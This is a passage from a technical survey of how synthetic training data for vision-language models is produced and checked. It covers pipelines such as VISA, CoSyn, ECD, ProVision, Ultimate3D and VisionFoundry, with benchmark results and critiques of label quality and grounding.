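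*Instruction Mining From Images* (Kasoura, Damianos and colleagues, 2026) describes a small project in Athens that brought some prompting back. The team found that models tend to write captions unless a short instruction steers them, so they added prompts such as "Try to ask an easy question for this image", with separate sets for mathematics, spatial relations and text in images. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote both the requests and the answers. The team then ranked the pairs with a reward model and kept the top 10,000. The reward model is built on DeBERTa, a text-only language model, so its score could not reflect whether an answer matched the picture.

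The selection leaned heavily towards everyday photographs. Three general question-answering collections supplied nearly 4,000 of the 10,000 examples, while one set of charts supplied 52. Kasoura and colleagues suggest that the model wrote worse requests for complicated images, but a text-only scorer that favours familiar conversation would produce the same pattern. They present the work as a proof of concept, without systematic ablations, and report no trained model that could show which explanation is correct.

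*PRISM* (He, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) criticises Oasis on different grounds, arguing that without a prompt, the teacher's own biases determine what the data contains. It therefore gives the teacher a role first. For a geometry diagram, one model might propose a proofreader of school mathematics papers who must check whether the diagram meets exam requirements. A second model then adds a list of rules, each marked by type and as critical, important or optional. The first model judges whether the image passes each rule and combines the results. An image that fails any critical rule fails overall. Otherwise, important rules count three times as much as optional ones, and the image needs at least half the available points to pass.

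About 250,000 images yielded 110,000 usable sets of rules. Training on 10,000 of them raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model from 9.5% to 30.1% on a test that requires every individual judgement and the overall verdict to be right. The test came from the same pipeline, which would normally make such a gain suspect, so He and colleagues had people relabel 100 test examples without seeing the original labels. The final human labels matched the generated ones on 98.55% of rules, and the model improved by almost the same amount on this subset, from 8.7% to 30.0%. The labels seem sound, although the test covers only the kind of task that the pipeline produces. The test's structure is useful for grounding because a fluent answer earns no credit unless every judgement about the image is right.

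### VISA, a pipeline that learns from failures

Most pipelines generate a batch, discard the bad examples and stop. *VISA* (Zeng, Tan and colleagues at the phone maker vivo, August 2026) instead uses a loop in which failures influence what the system generates next. It concerns instructions with several requirements, or constraints, such as a request to describe a photograph in under 80 words, in a particular format, and mention where the dog is relative to the bench.

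The loop starts with an image and a list of constraint types, 76 of which the researchers wrote. Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, removes the types that don't suit the image, such as spatial relations for a close-up portrait. The model can also propose new types, each with its own check, and a new type joins the list only after its check passes a test. Over 126 rounds the list grew to 310 types. Most additions concern the attributes of objects, their positions or the structure of the answer.

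Next, the system picks a set of constraints, favouring types that are rare in the data so far and types that the target model has often failed. It writes four candidate instructions, converts each into a vector and compares it with those of all the instructions it has already accepted:

chosen instruction = the candidate i with the largest minₚ distance(eᵢ, eₚ)

Here eᵢ is the candidate's vector and eₚ is the vector of an accepted instruction. The system finds each candidate's nearest neighbour among the accepted instructions and keeps the candidate whose nearest neighbour is furthest away. It writes an answer only after this selection. The prompt for this step also contains a rule against instructions that reveal visual evidence the model should find in the image, which matters for grounding.

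The third step is checking. Small programs test the constraints that code can verify, such as a word count or valid formatting, and a language model judges the rest, including whether statements about the image are right. The researchers found about 95% agreement between this judge and people on a sample. When an example fails, the system receives a report of which constraint failed and attempts a repair. It may edit the answer or, if the instruction doesn't suit the image, rewrite the instruction or drop a constraint. Of the 15,668 examples it accepted, 65.3% passed without repair and the others took one to three repair attempts.

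Finally, the target model, Qwen3.5-4B, attempts each accepted instruction, and the same checks count how many constraints it fails. The system stores this result and uses it when choosing constraints in later rounds. For this model, 82.6% of examples fell into the easy category and only 1.5% into the hard one. It failed most often on counting constraints, missing 11.6% of them.

The checks can also provide a verifiable reward. For an answer with m constraints, where vⱼ is 1 if the answer meets constraint j and 0 if it doesn't,

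reward = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₘ) / m

so an answer that meets four of five constraints earns 0.8. Some of these checks are a judge model's opinions, so the reward is only partly verifiable in the strict sense.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on MM-IFEval, a benchmark with 300 questions about constraints on the answer and 100 that depend more on perceiving the image.

| Model | Constraint questions | Perception questions | Average |
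|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 62.7 | 55.0 | 60.8 |
| With 23,000 examples from an earlier pipeline | 65.7 | 46.0 | 60.8 |
| With VISA, one pass and no feedback | 64.9 | 46.0 | 60.2 |
| With VISA, adding repair | 65.6 | 48.0 | 61.2 |
| With VISA, adding repair and memory | 67.1 | 51.0 | 63.1 |
| With full VISA data, supervised | 67.2 | 54.0 | 63.9 |
| With full VISA data, reinforcement learning | 66.9 | 59.0 | 64.9 |
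| Qwen3.5-9B, for comparison | 63.9 | 60.0 | 63.0 |

Ordinary synthetic instructions made the small model better at obeying constraints but nine points worse at perception questions, which depend on the image. One would expect this if the training data mostly rewarded things a model can do without using the picture, such as writing exactly three bullet points. Each part of VISA recovered some of the loss, but even the full supervised version ended one point below the untrained model, and only reinforcement learning improved on the untrained model. There were 100 perception questions, so each point is one question, and the four-point gain is encouraging but not secure. The nine-point drop is more believable because two different datasets produced it.

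Results on seven general benchmarks fit this reading. Supervised training raised the average from 70.5 to 71.0, but the score on HallusionBench, which tests for hallucination and visual illusion, fell from 56.0 to 54.1. Reinforcement learning raised the average to 72.9 and the HallusionBench score to 57.5. More than half of that gain in the average came from MathVista, a mathematics test on which the score rose by 9.1 points.

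VISA takes about 20 seconds per accepted example because of the extra candidates, checks and repairs. It doesn't measure visual necessity directly, though it already runs the target model on every example and could run it again without the image. VISA also instructs the generator not to reveal visual evidence, but no later step enforces this.

### How the large open collections are built

VISA's 15,000 examples are a tiny set compared with the collections developers use to train general models. Developers build those collections mostly from existing datasets, which they convert, clean and rewrite.

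*FineVision* (Wiedmann, Zohar and colleagues, 2025) has the most instruction examples of the three recent collections considered here. It combines more than 200 public sources into 24.3 million examples with 17.3 million images. Anthropic's Claude helped write the scripts that turned each source's labels into conversations, and people reviewed the scripts and samples of the output. A label such as "cat left of dog" becomes a yes-or-no question, and an existing caption becomes the answer to "Describe this image". The facts in the answers still come from the source, whether a person or another model supplied them.

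The team trained the same 460-million-parameter model on four collections and averaged its scores over 11 benchmarks. FineVision reached 49.6, ahead of Cambrian-7M at 44.6, The Cauldron at 38.9 and LLaVA-OneVision's data at 35.9. About 1% of FineVision's images also appeared in common test sets, compared with 2 to 3% for the others, and removing the overlap lowered its score by only 1.6 points, so leakage doesn't explain the lead. FineVision's larger size might explain a good part of it. Every run had the same number of steps, enough for more than one pass over FineVision, so the runs on smaller collections must have repeated their examples many more times.

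Judge models also rated every exchange in FineVision from 1 to 5, including on how far the answer depended on the image. Wiedmann and colleagues found that keeping a broad range of exchanges worked better than filtering aggressively by rating. This seems to conflict with the gains from selecting image-dependent examples described earlier. One possible reason is that the visual dependency rating may reflect the difficulty of the visual task more than whether the image is necessary. Charts and tables received relatively low marks for visual dependency, partly because many of the questions only ask for a value to be looked up, even though looking it up requires the image.

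*LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) uses machine-written text much earlier in training. Before instruction tuning, the model trained on 85 million images captioned by another model, 65 million in English and 20 million in Chinese. To choose the images, the team matched each one to its nearest entries in a list of 500,000 concepts and gave images with rare concepts a higher chance of selection. This method needs no existing captions, which helps with collections that have poor captions or none. In a test with 2 million images, the balanced selection beat a random one on 25 of 27 benchmarks. In a separate test, increasing the captioned data from nothing to 4 million and then 85 million images improved scores on all ten benchmarks.

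For instruction tuning, the project assembled 22 million examples of its own, which performed about as well as FineVision. Merging the two sets into 46 million examples gave the best results on nearly all of 16 benchmarks. However, the team doubled the batch size for the merged set to keep the number of steps equal, so that model also processed twice as many examples. The comparison doesn't show whether the benefit came from variety or from more training.

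For the third collection, Honey-Data-15M, *Bee* (Zhang, Ni and colleagues, 2025) rewrote far more of the text. The team started with about 24 million image-text pairs from public datasets, removed duplicates, and used Qwen2.5-VL-72B to discard requests that didn't suit the image, such as a request to solve a function when the picture shows only oranges. Many of the remaining answers were short, so Qwen models rewrote them with step-by-step reasoning. When a rewritten answer reached a different conclusion from the original, or when the source was known to be difficult, a leading proprietary model wrote a longer solution. The finished set has about 12.1 million examples with the shorter step-by-step answers and 2.9 million with the longer solutions. The team reports that each processing stage improved results across a wide range of benchmarks.

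The check in this pipeline compares the new answer with the old one, which works well if the old answer is reliable. But the source list includes about 471,000 examples labelled LLaVA-Instruct and 721,000 labelled ALLaVA, whose answers came from GPT-4 or GPT-4 Vision. If text-only GPT-4 gave a wrong answer about a photograph in 2023, a better model that describes the photograph correctly in 2025 will fail the check. The example then goes to a stronger model, and if its answer also differs from the old one, the pipeline discards the example. It is worse if the newer model repeats the mistake, because the error then enters the new collection with added reasoning.

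At least outsiders can see this, because the collection is public. Zhang and colleagues contrast such projects with "semi-open" models like Qwen2.5-VL, whose developers release the weights but not the data. Recent technical reports, such as those from Kuaishou and from Lee and colleagues, describe what their teacher models wrote. These descriptions help other developers, but nobody can measure how much the examples depend on their images without the examples themselves.

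### Molmo and the case for not copying

Deitke, Clark and colleagues (2024), mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, instead built a family of models called Molmo without training data from closed multimodal models. *Molmo and PixMo* describes their data, PixMo, which includes very detailed captions, free-form questions and answers about images, and a set whose answers are points in the image. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), the team collected all of it without external proprietary vision-language models. This restriction covers only models that take images, so it doesn't rule out help from a text-only language model.

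There is a good case for this restraint. If an open model succeeds by learning from GPT-4 Vision's answers, that shows GPT-4 Vision can be copied, but not how to build such a model without one to copy. A model trained on another model's answers also tends to learn its mistakes. In ALLaVA's small check, the human answers in Vision-Flan were right more often than GPT-4 Vision's. Pointing data is also useful for grounding, because it is hard to guess from a question alone where in a picture the answer lies.

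The survey reports that the 72-billion-parameter Molmo beat open models such as Llama 3.2 90B and matched GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet across 11 academic benchmarks and 325,231 pairwise comparisons by people. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* is more cautious, reporting near-parity with the older GPT-4V. On either account, Molmo showed that an open project could be competitive in 2024 without copying a closed multimodal model.

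The Molmo comparison did not show that human data is better than distilled data, because it compared whole systems that also differed in language model, image encoder and amount of training. The largest Molmo combined PixMo with Alibaba's Qwen2-72B language model and OpenAI's CLIP image encoder, both trained on private data, so the survey's phrase "built entirely from scratch" is an overstatement. A later claim in favor of distilled data has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues report that Bee-8B, trained on Honey-Data-15M, set a new best result among fully open models, but it also started from Qwen3-8B, a newer language model than Molmo's.

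A fairer test would keep the model and images the same and change only the source of the text. In the Oasis comparison, which comes closest, the generated requests and answers beat the original annotations by 1.2 points on average. Those annotations were a mixture from many public datasets and probably less careful than PixMo's, so this is weak evidence against Molmo's approach. It does suggest a middle course, which is to generate the text with an open-weight model, as Oasis and VISA did. This avoids depending on a closed company's product, although the student can still inherit the teacher's errors.

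Honey-Data-15M already mixes the two approaches. It includes about 237,000 examples from PixMo-CapQA, one of PixMo's question-and-answer sets, and some of these examples now have long answers written by proprietary models.

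## Images and answers produced by programs

When a teacher model writes the answers, its errors reach the student. Programmatic generation can avoid this by using a program to derive both the image and the answer from the same facts, such as the numbers in a table or the position of a camera. If the program is correct, the label is correct too, and nobody has to inspect the image to check it.

An image generator can draw something that resembles a bar chart with four given values, but it leaves no record of how tall the bars came out. *Multimodal Self-Instruct* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) used code instead, because most text-to-image models can't control details finely enough to keep the picture consistent with its text.

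### From a table to a question

Suppose a program starts from an invented table of loans at four library branches:

| Branch | Books lent |
|---|---|
| North | 120 |
| South | 95 |
| East | 140 |
| West | 60 |

A few lines of Python are enough to produce a complete training example:

```
loans = {"North": 120, "South": 95, "East": 140, "West": 60}
plt.bar(list(loans), list(loans.values()))
plt.ylabel("Books lent")
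question = "How many more books did the busiest branch lend than the quietest?"
answer = max(loans.values()) - min(loans.values())
```

The last line gives 140 − 60 = 80. Because the numbers are invented, a student model can't infer 80 from the question and has to read two bars to find it. The program can also repeat the question after lowering East to 100, which makes North the busiest branch and changes the answer to 60. Zhu and colleagues used programs to draw many of their test pairs on this principle.

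An exact answer can still be a bad label. If the vertical axis stops at 130, the top of East's bar is cut off and the answer of 80 can't be read from the picture. If the chart has no printed values, a careful reader might take East for 143 and West for 57, and answer 86. That falls outside the 5% margin allowed by ChartQA, a test built from real charts, which here would accept 76 to 84. The question can also be ambiguous, since the "busiest" branch might be the one with the most visitors. And if the program always sorts the bars by height, a student can learn to subtract the last bar from the first without comparing them.

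In many pipelines, a language model reads the program that produces the image and writes both the question and the answer, instead of the program computing the answer. This allows far more varied questions, but the answer is then a model's prediction.

### Charts, documents and diagrams drawn by code

Multimodal Self-Instruct is an early general version of this approach. GPT-4 Turbo proposes an idea for a picture, makes up the data and writes the plotting code. After the code runs, the model uses the idea, data and code to write questions with reasoned answers. One example is a clock showing 8:10, with questions about the time, the time after eight hours of work, and the number the hour hand pointed to before a 90-minute workout. The last question is imprecise, even though the picture is exact. The workout began at 6:40, when the hour hand was between two numbers, so the reference answer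 is "6 or 7".

To reduce errors, the team had the model answer each question several times and kept the most common answer. Road maps are closer to the ideal because a random walk creates the route before the code draws the map.

The team tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on 62,476 of these examples. Accuracy on new pictures from the same pipeline rose from 10.5% to 30.3% for charts, from 15.8% to 51.8% for tables and from 0.3% to 67.7% for road maps. GPT-4 Vision scored 23.3% on the maps. The tuned model improved less on ChartQA's real charts, from 19.9% to 23.9%. Its accuracy stayed at 16.5% on dials and gauges, which were not in the training data.

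Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, extended the idea to 400,000 images in a system called CoSyn. They write the process as

P(I, T | q) = P_LM(C | q) · P(I | C) · P_LM(T | C)

where q is a request such as "nutrition labels", C is code, I is the image and T is the set of questions and answers. A language model writes the code, a rendering tool turns the code into an image, and a language model writes the text from the code. The last factor doesn't contain I. The model that writes the questions therefore has no way to notice that two labels overlap or that a detail in the code is invisible in the picture.

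CoSyn uses 11 rendering tools, including Matplotlib for charts, HTML for documents and LilyPond for sheet music. It varies the topics by giving the language model a persona, such as a science-fiction novelist who likes alien worlds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the data and code, and the cheaper GPT-4o mini wrote the questions and answers. The whole set cost about $8,000, or two cents an image.

The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures and averaged its scores over seven tests of charts, documents, screenshots and other images with text:

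| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| About 1 million images from other academic datasets | 58.7 |
| 400,000 CoSyn images | 70.5 |
| Both of these | 74.7 |
| The tests' own training images | 75.9 |
| The tests' own images and the academic ones | 77.3 |
| All three sources | 80.9 |

Training on CoSyn data alone came within 5.4 points of training on the tests' own training data, a strong result for images that nobody photographed or annotated. Adding CoSyn to the other two sources raised the score on questions about tables from 53.6 to 65.8, but it raised the score on TextVQA, which uses photographs containing text, only from 81.8 to 82.0.

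A smaller test shows better transfer to photographs. The team tuned a model on 7,000 generated nutrition labels and tested it on 100 questions they had written about photographs of real labels. The model beat most open models, including some trained on millions of images. A hundred questions are too few to rank models with similar scores, but the result suggests that a developer can correct a specific weakness with a small, targeted dataset.

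*Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes ECD, a dataset of charts designed to look like those in scientific papers. It has 10,535 images and 321,544 questions. People wrote 29 plotting functions, one for each chart type, and GPT-4o supplied only the data and labels. For figures with several panels, GPT-4o received the earlier panels before making the next one, so that the panels would belong together. It then edited the code to add arrows, shading, insets and other variations. GPT-4o also rated the charts, and the team kept those that scored above the average.

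GPT-4o also wrote the questions and answers, this time with access to the image as well as the code and data. The team tuned four models on ECD and tested them on ChartQA and on CharXiv, a set of charts from scientific papers. CharXiv separates descriptive questions, such as how an axis is labeled, from questions that require reasoning.

| Base model | CharXiv, descriptive | CharXiv, reasoning | ChartQA |
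|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 38.9 → 59.1 | 19.7 → 21.8 | 64.6 → 68.6 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | 52.7 → 61.9 | 25.4 → 26.9 | 77.0 → 77.3 |
| Phi-3-Vision | 60.5 → 68.0 | 31.5 → 33.4 | 81.9 → 84.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.4 → 74.2 | 41.2 → 40.2 | 83.0 → 85.3 |

All four models became much better at reading information from real charts, but their reasoning about the charts hardly improved, and the strongest model became slightly worse at it. The gain is still useful for grounding, because a model that misreads an axis will reason from incorrect information.

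The questions in ECD's own test are also hard to answer by guessing. A random-guessing baseline with GPT-4o scored 3.1% on that test, compared with 30.0% on ChartQA. As the library example suggests, invented data seems to make the answer hard to find without the chart.

The pictures are less dependable than the code. To build that test, the team ran the same pipeline and had people inspect 1,596 charts that survived the initial filtering. The reviewers removed 372 (23%) for serious visual problems and repaired minor faults in others. No one reviewed the training charts this way, so many of them probably have similar faults.

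### Questions computed from a scene graph

Programs can also write questions about real photographs if someone first turns the photographs into data, such as scene graphs. A scene graph lists the objects in an image, their attributes and the relations between them. For example, it might record a red mug, a red book and a brown table, with the mug on the table. A program can then fill in a template to produce the question "How many red objects are there?" and count the red objects in the graph to get the answer, two.

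*ProVision* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses 24 such programs for single images and 14 for groups of images to generate more than 10 million examples. No language model writes the answers, so arithmetic errors and invented details can't enter at that step. But the programs work only from a description of the photograph, which may be wrong or incomplete. If the description omits one of three red pens, for example, the program counts two.

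Some of the scene graphs came from Visual Genome, a public collection annotated by people. For another 120,000 photographs, the team used a chain of models to find objects, outline them, label their attributes and relations, and estimate depth. The attribute model was right about 90% of the time. If its errors are independent, all three attributes will be correct in only about 73% of questions that depend on three.

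In the fairest test, ProVision examples replaced 20% of LLaVA-1.5's instruction data, so the total amount of data stayed the same. The 7-billion-parameter model's average over eight benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 58.7, and its score on RealWorldQA, a test with real photographs, rose from 54.2 to 57.9. Apart from run-to-run noise, the gain must come from the examples themselves.

Replacing too much of the training data with generated examples can lower performance. Mantis, an 8-billion-parameter model for questions about several images, improved slightly when generated examples replaced 20% of its data, with its average score rising from 59.1 to 59.7 for a mixture of answer formats. When they replaced half, the average fell to between 58.2 and 58.6, depending on the format.

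Human-annotated scene graphs worked slightly better than model-made ones. Adding ProVision data to xGen-MM-4B only during instruction tuning raised its average over 11 benchmarks from 58.5 to 59.5 with Visual Genome's human-annotated graphs and to 58.9 with the model-made ones. The two sets also used different photographs, so the gap doesn't reflect annotation quality alone.

### Rendered scenes with known cameras

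Charts are flat, and scene graphs seldom record which way an object faces. A 3D renderer can supply that information because the program decides where to put the camera. He, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Ultimate3D*, used this to teach models about camera position. Their program describes each view with three numbers:

β = (φ, θ, D)

Here φ is the direction the object faces relative to the camera, θ is the camera's angle above or below the object, and D is the distance between them, measured in object sizes. The program sorts these into eight orientations, three viewpoints and three distances, which makes 72 combinations. It rendered all 72 for each of 1,180 3D models, such as police vans and lawn mowers, to make about 85,000 images.

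This design helps ground answers in the image. The answer to the same question about the same van changes when the camera moves, and every answer is equally common, so a student model doesn't benefit from favouring one. Real photographs mostly show the front of objects, and untuned models often answer "front" regardless of the image.

The renders look artificial, so a diffusion model repaints each one, guided by its depth map and edges. Repainting adds realistic surfaces and backgrounds but weakens the guarantee. In a user study of 225 images, people judged that 93% kept the shape and structure of the original render. The training set also contains 18,000 real photographs of people, because good 3D models of people are scarce. GPT-4o turned the camera data into 240,000 questions and answers.

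The accompanying benchmark has a nominal size of 8,000, although the parts listed in the paper add up to 6,843 questions, 3,600 on generated images and 3,243 on real photographs. The researchers later added a test based on ImageNet3D, an independent collection of photographs with human-annotated object poses. Orientation results for Qwen3-VL-8B show how much the gain depends on the pictures:

| Test images | Before tuning | After tuning |
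|---|---|---|
| Generated images | 41.9% | 80.8% |
| Real photographs in the Ultimate3D benchmark | 26.9% | 62.5% |
| ImageNet3D photographs | 20.5% | 34.4% |

The middle row somewhat overstates the method's benefit, since 800 of those photographs come from the same collection as the photographs of people used in training. On ImageNet3D, a stricter test, the gain is about a third of the gain on generated images. It is still real progress, as guessing would score 12.5%. The much more capable GPT-5.5 scored 62.5% on the generated images and 45.9% on the benchmark's real photographs, so a small model trained on targeted data outperformed it on this narrow skill.

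Tuning LLaVA-1.6-13B only on Ultimate3D lowered its score on VQAv2, a general test of questions about photographs, from 80.0% to 78.8%. Tuning on an equal mixture of Ultimate3D and ordinary LLaVA data brought the score back to 80.0%.

Exact camera data also produces labels that can't be reliably determined from the image. Under the benchmark's rules, a camera 14° above the object has a "horizontal" view and one at 16° has a "top" view, but no one can reliably see the difference. In an error analysis of three tuned models, two annotators labelled images that all three had got wrong. The annotators matched the official orientation label for 83–93% of these images, but the viewpoint and distance labels for only 43–70%. Many of the models' apparent mistakes about viewpoint and distance therefore come from arbitrary boundaries between labels.

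### Cues from templates and rendering styles

Even a correct label on a clear picture gives only weak supervision if a model can predict the answer from some regularity in the question, the form of the answer or the look of the picture.

A language model with a limited set of question patterns wrote nearly three quarters of the training questions in ChartQA, and people wrote the rest. The CoSyn team's model, trained without CoSyn data, correctly answered 92.2% of the machine-written test questions and 70.4% of the human-written ones. Adding CoSyn data raised these figures to 93.4% and 79.1%. Human questions may be harder, which would leave a gap under any training. Still, nearly all the improvement was on the human questions, whose patterns the original training data covered less well.

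The answer format can also determine whether generated data helps or hurts. The ProVision team stored each example both as a multiple-choice question and as a short-answer question. Training on LLaVA's original data gave 58% accuracy on a test of two-dimensional visual skills. When the generated examples replaced half of that data, accuracy was 54% with short answers, 61% with multiple choice and 65% with an equal mixture. The generators and the source of facts were the same in all three cases.

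The strongest evidence on images comes from the ECD team's comparison of chart datasets, all used to tune LLaVA-Next-8B. Training on ChartBench, a synthetic set of mostly yes-or-no questions, raised the score on its own test from 58.6% to 75.1% but lowered the score on CharXiv's real charts from 35.1% to 32.9%. ReachQA, another synthetic set, raised the score on its own test from 15.7% to 24.4% but lowered the CharXiv score to 30.7%. ECD raised the CharXiv score to 51.6%. Its size doesn't explain this gain, since ECD reached 40.5% with only 2,000 images and five questions per image, fewer of both than ReachQA's 3,700 images and 22,000 questions.

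Variety is a plausible explanation, and some controlled results support it. With the number of images held constant, increasing the number of chart types in ECD from 5 to 29 steadily improved accuracy on CharXiv. Adding visual variations made the charts statistically more similar to CharXiv's, but the team didn't train a model without them, so their effect on accuracy is unknown. In CoSyn, training on 45,000 charts from five rendering tools gave 75.2% on ChartQA, slightly better than the 73.9% from the same number made with Matplotlib alone. Changing the model that wrote the code made a larger difference in a separate test with 100,000 charts, where accuracy was 77.2% with code from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 72.4% with code from GPT-4o.

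More data from the same generator has diminishing returns on real charts. As ECD grew from 2,000 to 20,000 images, accuracy on CharXiv, which uses real charts, rose from 40.5% to 48.9%, but it slipped to 48.3% at 40,000 images. Accuracy on ReachQA's synthetic test rose from 22.3% to 24.8% as ECD grew from 20,000 to 40,000 images, so a developer who used only that test would miss the plateau on real charts.

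Ultimate3D's distance questions show a renderer's influence most clearly. After training, three models recognised 88–91% of generated long shots but only 14–22% of real ones in ImageNet3D, below the 33% expected from guessing. Accuracy on real long shots had been higher before training. The Ultimate3D team attributes this to its clean, centred objects, which look nothing like a distant car on a cluttered street. The photographs also had no distance labels, so the team inferred them from how much of the frame the object filled, which may explain some of the failure.

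Real data can supply some of what rendered images lack. For CoSyn, a language model also edited the code for 65,000 images so that a known colour marked the place each question refers to, and a program read the coordinates from the marked pixels. A model trained on these points clicked the right place 68.0% of the time on ScreenSpot, a test with real screenshots. A model trained on 155,000 human-annotated images reached 68.5%, and one trained on both sets reached 74.9%.

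## Images made by text-to-image models

Text-to-image models can produce realistic pictures of almost anything a student model needs to be trained on, using only a written prompt. This includes scenes that are hard to draw with code, such as a wet snowbank or a penguin in a desert, though code can draw a bar chart exactly. The training label usually follows the prompt, so it can be wrong if the picture doesn't show what the prompt describes.

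Most pipelines of this kind have two steps:

(t, q, a) = L(topic)

x = G(t)

A language model writes a prompt, a question and an answer, and an image generator draws a picture from the prompt. Suppose the prompt describes a sailboat with its bow pointing left, and the question asks which way the bow points. If the generator draws the bow pointing right, the answer is still "left" and doesn't match the image. Images drawn by code mostly avoid this problem.

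Pictures that don't match their text also teach the student to rely less on clear visual evidence, even when the picture is correct. If one boat in five points the wrong way, a student that reads every picture perfectly minimises its loss by giving the direction in the picture a probability of 0.8 instead of 1.

### Which details generators get wrong

Image generators have improved quickly. On the prompt-following test in *UniGenBench++* (2025), Google's Nano Banana scored 87.3 and its successor, Nano Banana Pro, scored 92.7. The newer model scored 99.2 on colour, but 90.3 on quantities and 85.7 on negation, such as a request to leave something out. *SANEval* (2026) also lists counts, spatial relations and matching attributes to the right object as persistent problems. Unfortunately, these are the details that make good perception questions, because they can't be guessed from the text.

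Text-to-image models can fail to follow even simple layout instructions. In *BizGenEval* (2026), a test of commercial graphics, one prompt specified that each panel's label be strictly inside the panel's top-left corner, and Nano Banana Pro did not follow this instruction.

Automatic checks can catch some of these errors, but their quality varies widely. The evaluator in *BizGenEval* answers specific questions about a picture and agreed with people 90.9% of the time. The scores in *SANEval*, which come from an object detector and scoring rules, correlated only weakly (0.104) with people's average ratings.

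### Two early pipelines

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Enhanced Visual Instruction Tuning with Synthesized Image-Dialogue Data*, described StableLLaVA, an early system. ChatGPT wrote short lists of keywords for the image generator Stable Diffusion, and then wrote dialogues from the same keywords. This produced about 126,000 image-dialogue pairs. Some images showed deliberately odd scenes, such as a giraffe walking through a narrow corridor, and the dialogue asked what was unusual. A student model can't answer that question without the picture, so the design was good for grounding.

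The filters applied only to the text, removing repetitive prompts and limiting prompts to ten keywords and dialogues to 500 characters. None checked whether an image showed what its prompt described. Adding the data to LLaVA-1.5's training set still raised the 13-billion-parameter model's MMBench score from 67.7 to 69.1. The paper doesn't compare this with adding the same amount of ordinary data, so the gain can't be attributed to the generated images.

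Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *SynthVLM*, did check the pictures. They started from existing captions, had a newer version of Stable Diffusion draw a million images, and scored each one:

score = CLIPScore(x, c) + 0.5 · SSIM(x, x′)

CLIPScore is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP, an image and text encoder, computes for the picture x and the caption c. The second term measures how much detail remains when the picture is shrunk to CLIP's input size and enlarged again, giving x′. The dataset consists of the 100,000 highest-scoring pairs. In a comparison on 1,000 captions, people preferred the generated picture to the original web image 758 times.

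A single similarity score for a whole scene is still a coarse check. A picture with four chairs would probably score almost as well as one with three, whichever number the caption gave. This matters less for SynthVLM than it would for instruction data, because the team used the pairs only to train the projector. Their 7-billion-parameter model beat LLaVA-1.5 on most tests with 18% as many captioned images. Gröger and colleagues later found that 10 to 20% of the standard images gives most of the benefit of projector training, which makes this saving less impressive.

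### VisionFoundry, from a skill to a picture

*VisionFoundry* (Zhou, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline that starts with only the name of a perceptual skill, such as "depth order". GPT-5.2 expands the name into lists of objects, attributes, scenes and styles, and the system then picks a random combination, such as a dumpster and a candle in a particular scene.

GPT-5.2 then writes an image prompt, a question and an answer in a single reply. For example, the question might be which object is closer to the camera, and the answer might be the dumpster. The instructions require the prompt to describe the fact that determines the answer, and they forbid questions about anything not visible in the image. Nano Banana then generates the image from the prompt.

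To check each picture, a language model turns the question and answer into one statement, such as "The dumpster is closer to the camera than the candle." Gemini 3 Pro then outputs yes or no for whether the picture matches the statement. If the output is no, the image generator can edit the picture to fit. If the picture keeps failing, the system discards the example and picks a new combination. It continues until it has 1,000 accepted examples for each of ten skills.

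To test the check, the team inspected all 140 pictures from one production run:

| | Check accepted | Check rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Picture was right | 99 | 10 |
| Picture was wrong | 1 | 30 |

The generator got 31 of the 140 pictures (22%) wrong, even though the prompts stated the crucial fact. The check accepted 100 pictures, and only one of them was wrong, a sailboat pointing the wrong way.

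The team trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on each skill separately and then on all ten together. The tests use existing images, mostly photographs. On MMVP, the model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both images in a similar-looking pair. CV-Bench-2D covers counting and position, and CV-Bench-3D covers depth and distance.

| Training data | MMVP pairs | CV-Bench-2D | CV-Bench-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
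| None | 35.3 | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| Orientation and direction | 36.0 | 68.4 | 73.9 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | 36.0 | 68.4 | 73.4 |
| Positional context | 38.0 | 67.9 | 73.5 |
| Spatial relationship | 36.0 | 67.9 | 72.7 |
| State and condition | 36.7 | 68.3 | 71.5 |
| Physical characteristics | 36.0 | 67.9 | 73.7 |
| Colour and appearance | 36.7 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Depth order | 35.3 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
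| Relative distance | 34.7 | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| Real-world spatial understanding | 36.0 | 67.3 | 73.0 |
| All ten skills | 42.0 | 72.4 | 76.5 |

In the last column, training on depth order came ninth out of ten on a test of depth, behind training on colour, though it should be among the best preparations. A thousand examples of any skill raised the score by at least 5.5 points, so most of that gain had little to do with the particular skill. The examples may have made the model rely more on images in general, or they may have taught it to give short answers in the test's format.

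Results from other models suggest that answer format played some part in the gains. Xiaomi's MiMo-VL-7B, run with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, rose from 50.5 to 81.6 on MMBench. Before the training, it probably often answered in a form that the scoring program couldn't use, since it is unlikely to have learned that much from ten thousand pictures about colour and position.

The other two columns are better evidence that the models learned something visual from the pictures. Training on single skills barely raised the scores on MMVP and CV-Bench-2D, while training on the full set raised them by 6.7 and 5.1 points. The full set was also ten times as large, so the table doesn't show whether variety or quantity was responsible. Reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 examples improved all three tested models on every perception test, although some gains were under a point.

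### R1-SyntheticVL and the consensus score

VisionFoundry's questions are short and simple. In *R1-SyntheticVL* (ICML 2026), Zhang, Lin and colleagues tried to generate harder problems in mathematics, science and chart reading, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 working as a group.

Generation starts from an existing problem or a description of a task. The models identify the knowledge and reasoning it requires, then choose a way to turn it into a new problem. They can change the numbers, swap what is given and what is asked, add an element such as an extra line in a triangle, or move the same logic to a new setting. A problem about colliding billiard balls might become one about colliding vehicles. The models then write a detailed prompt with the layout, values and geometric relations, and Nano Banana Pro draws the picture.

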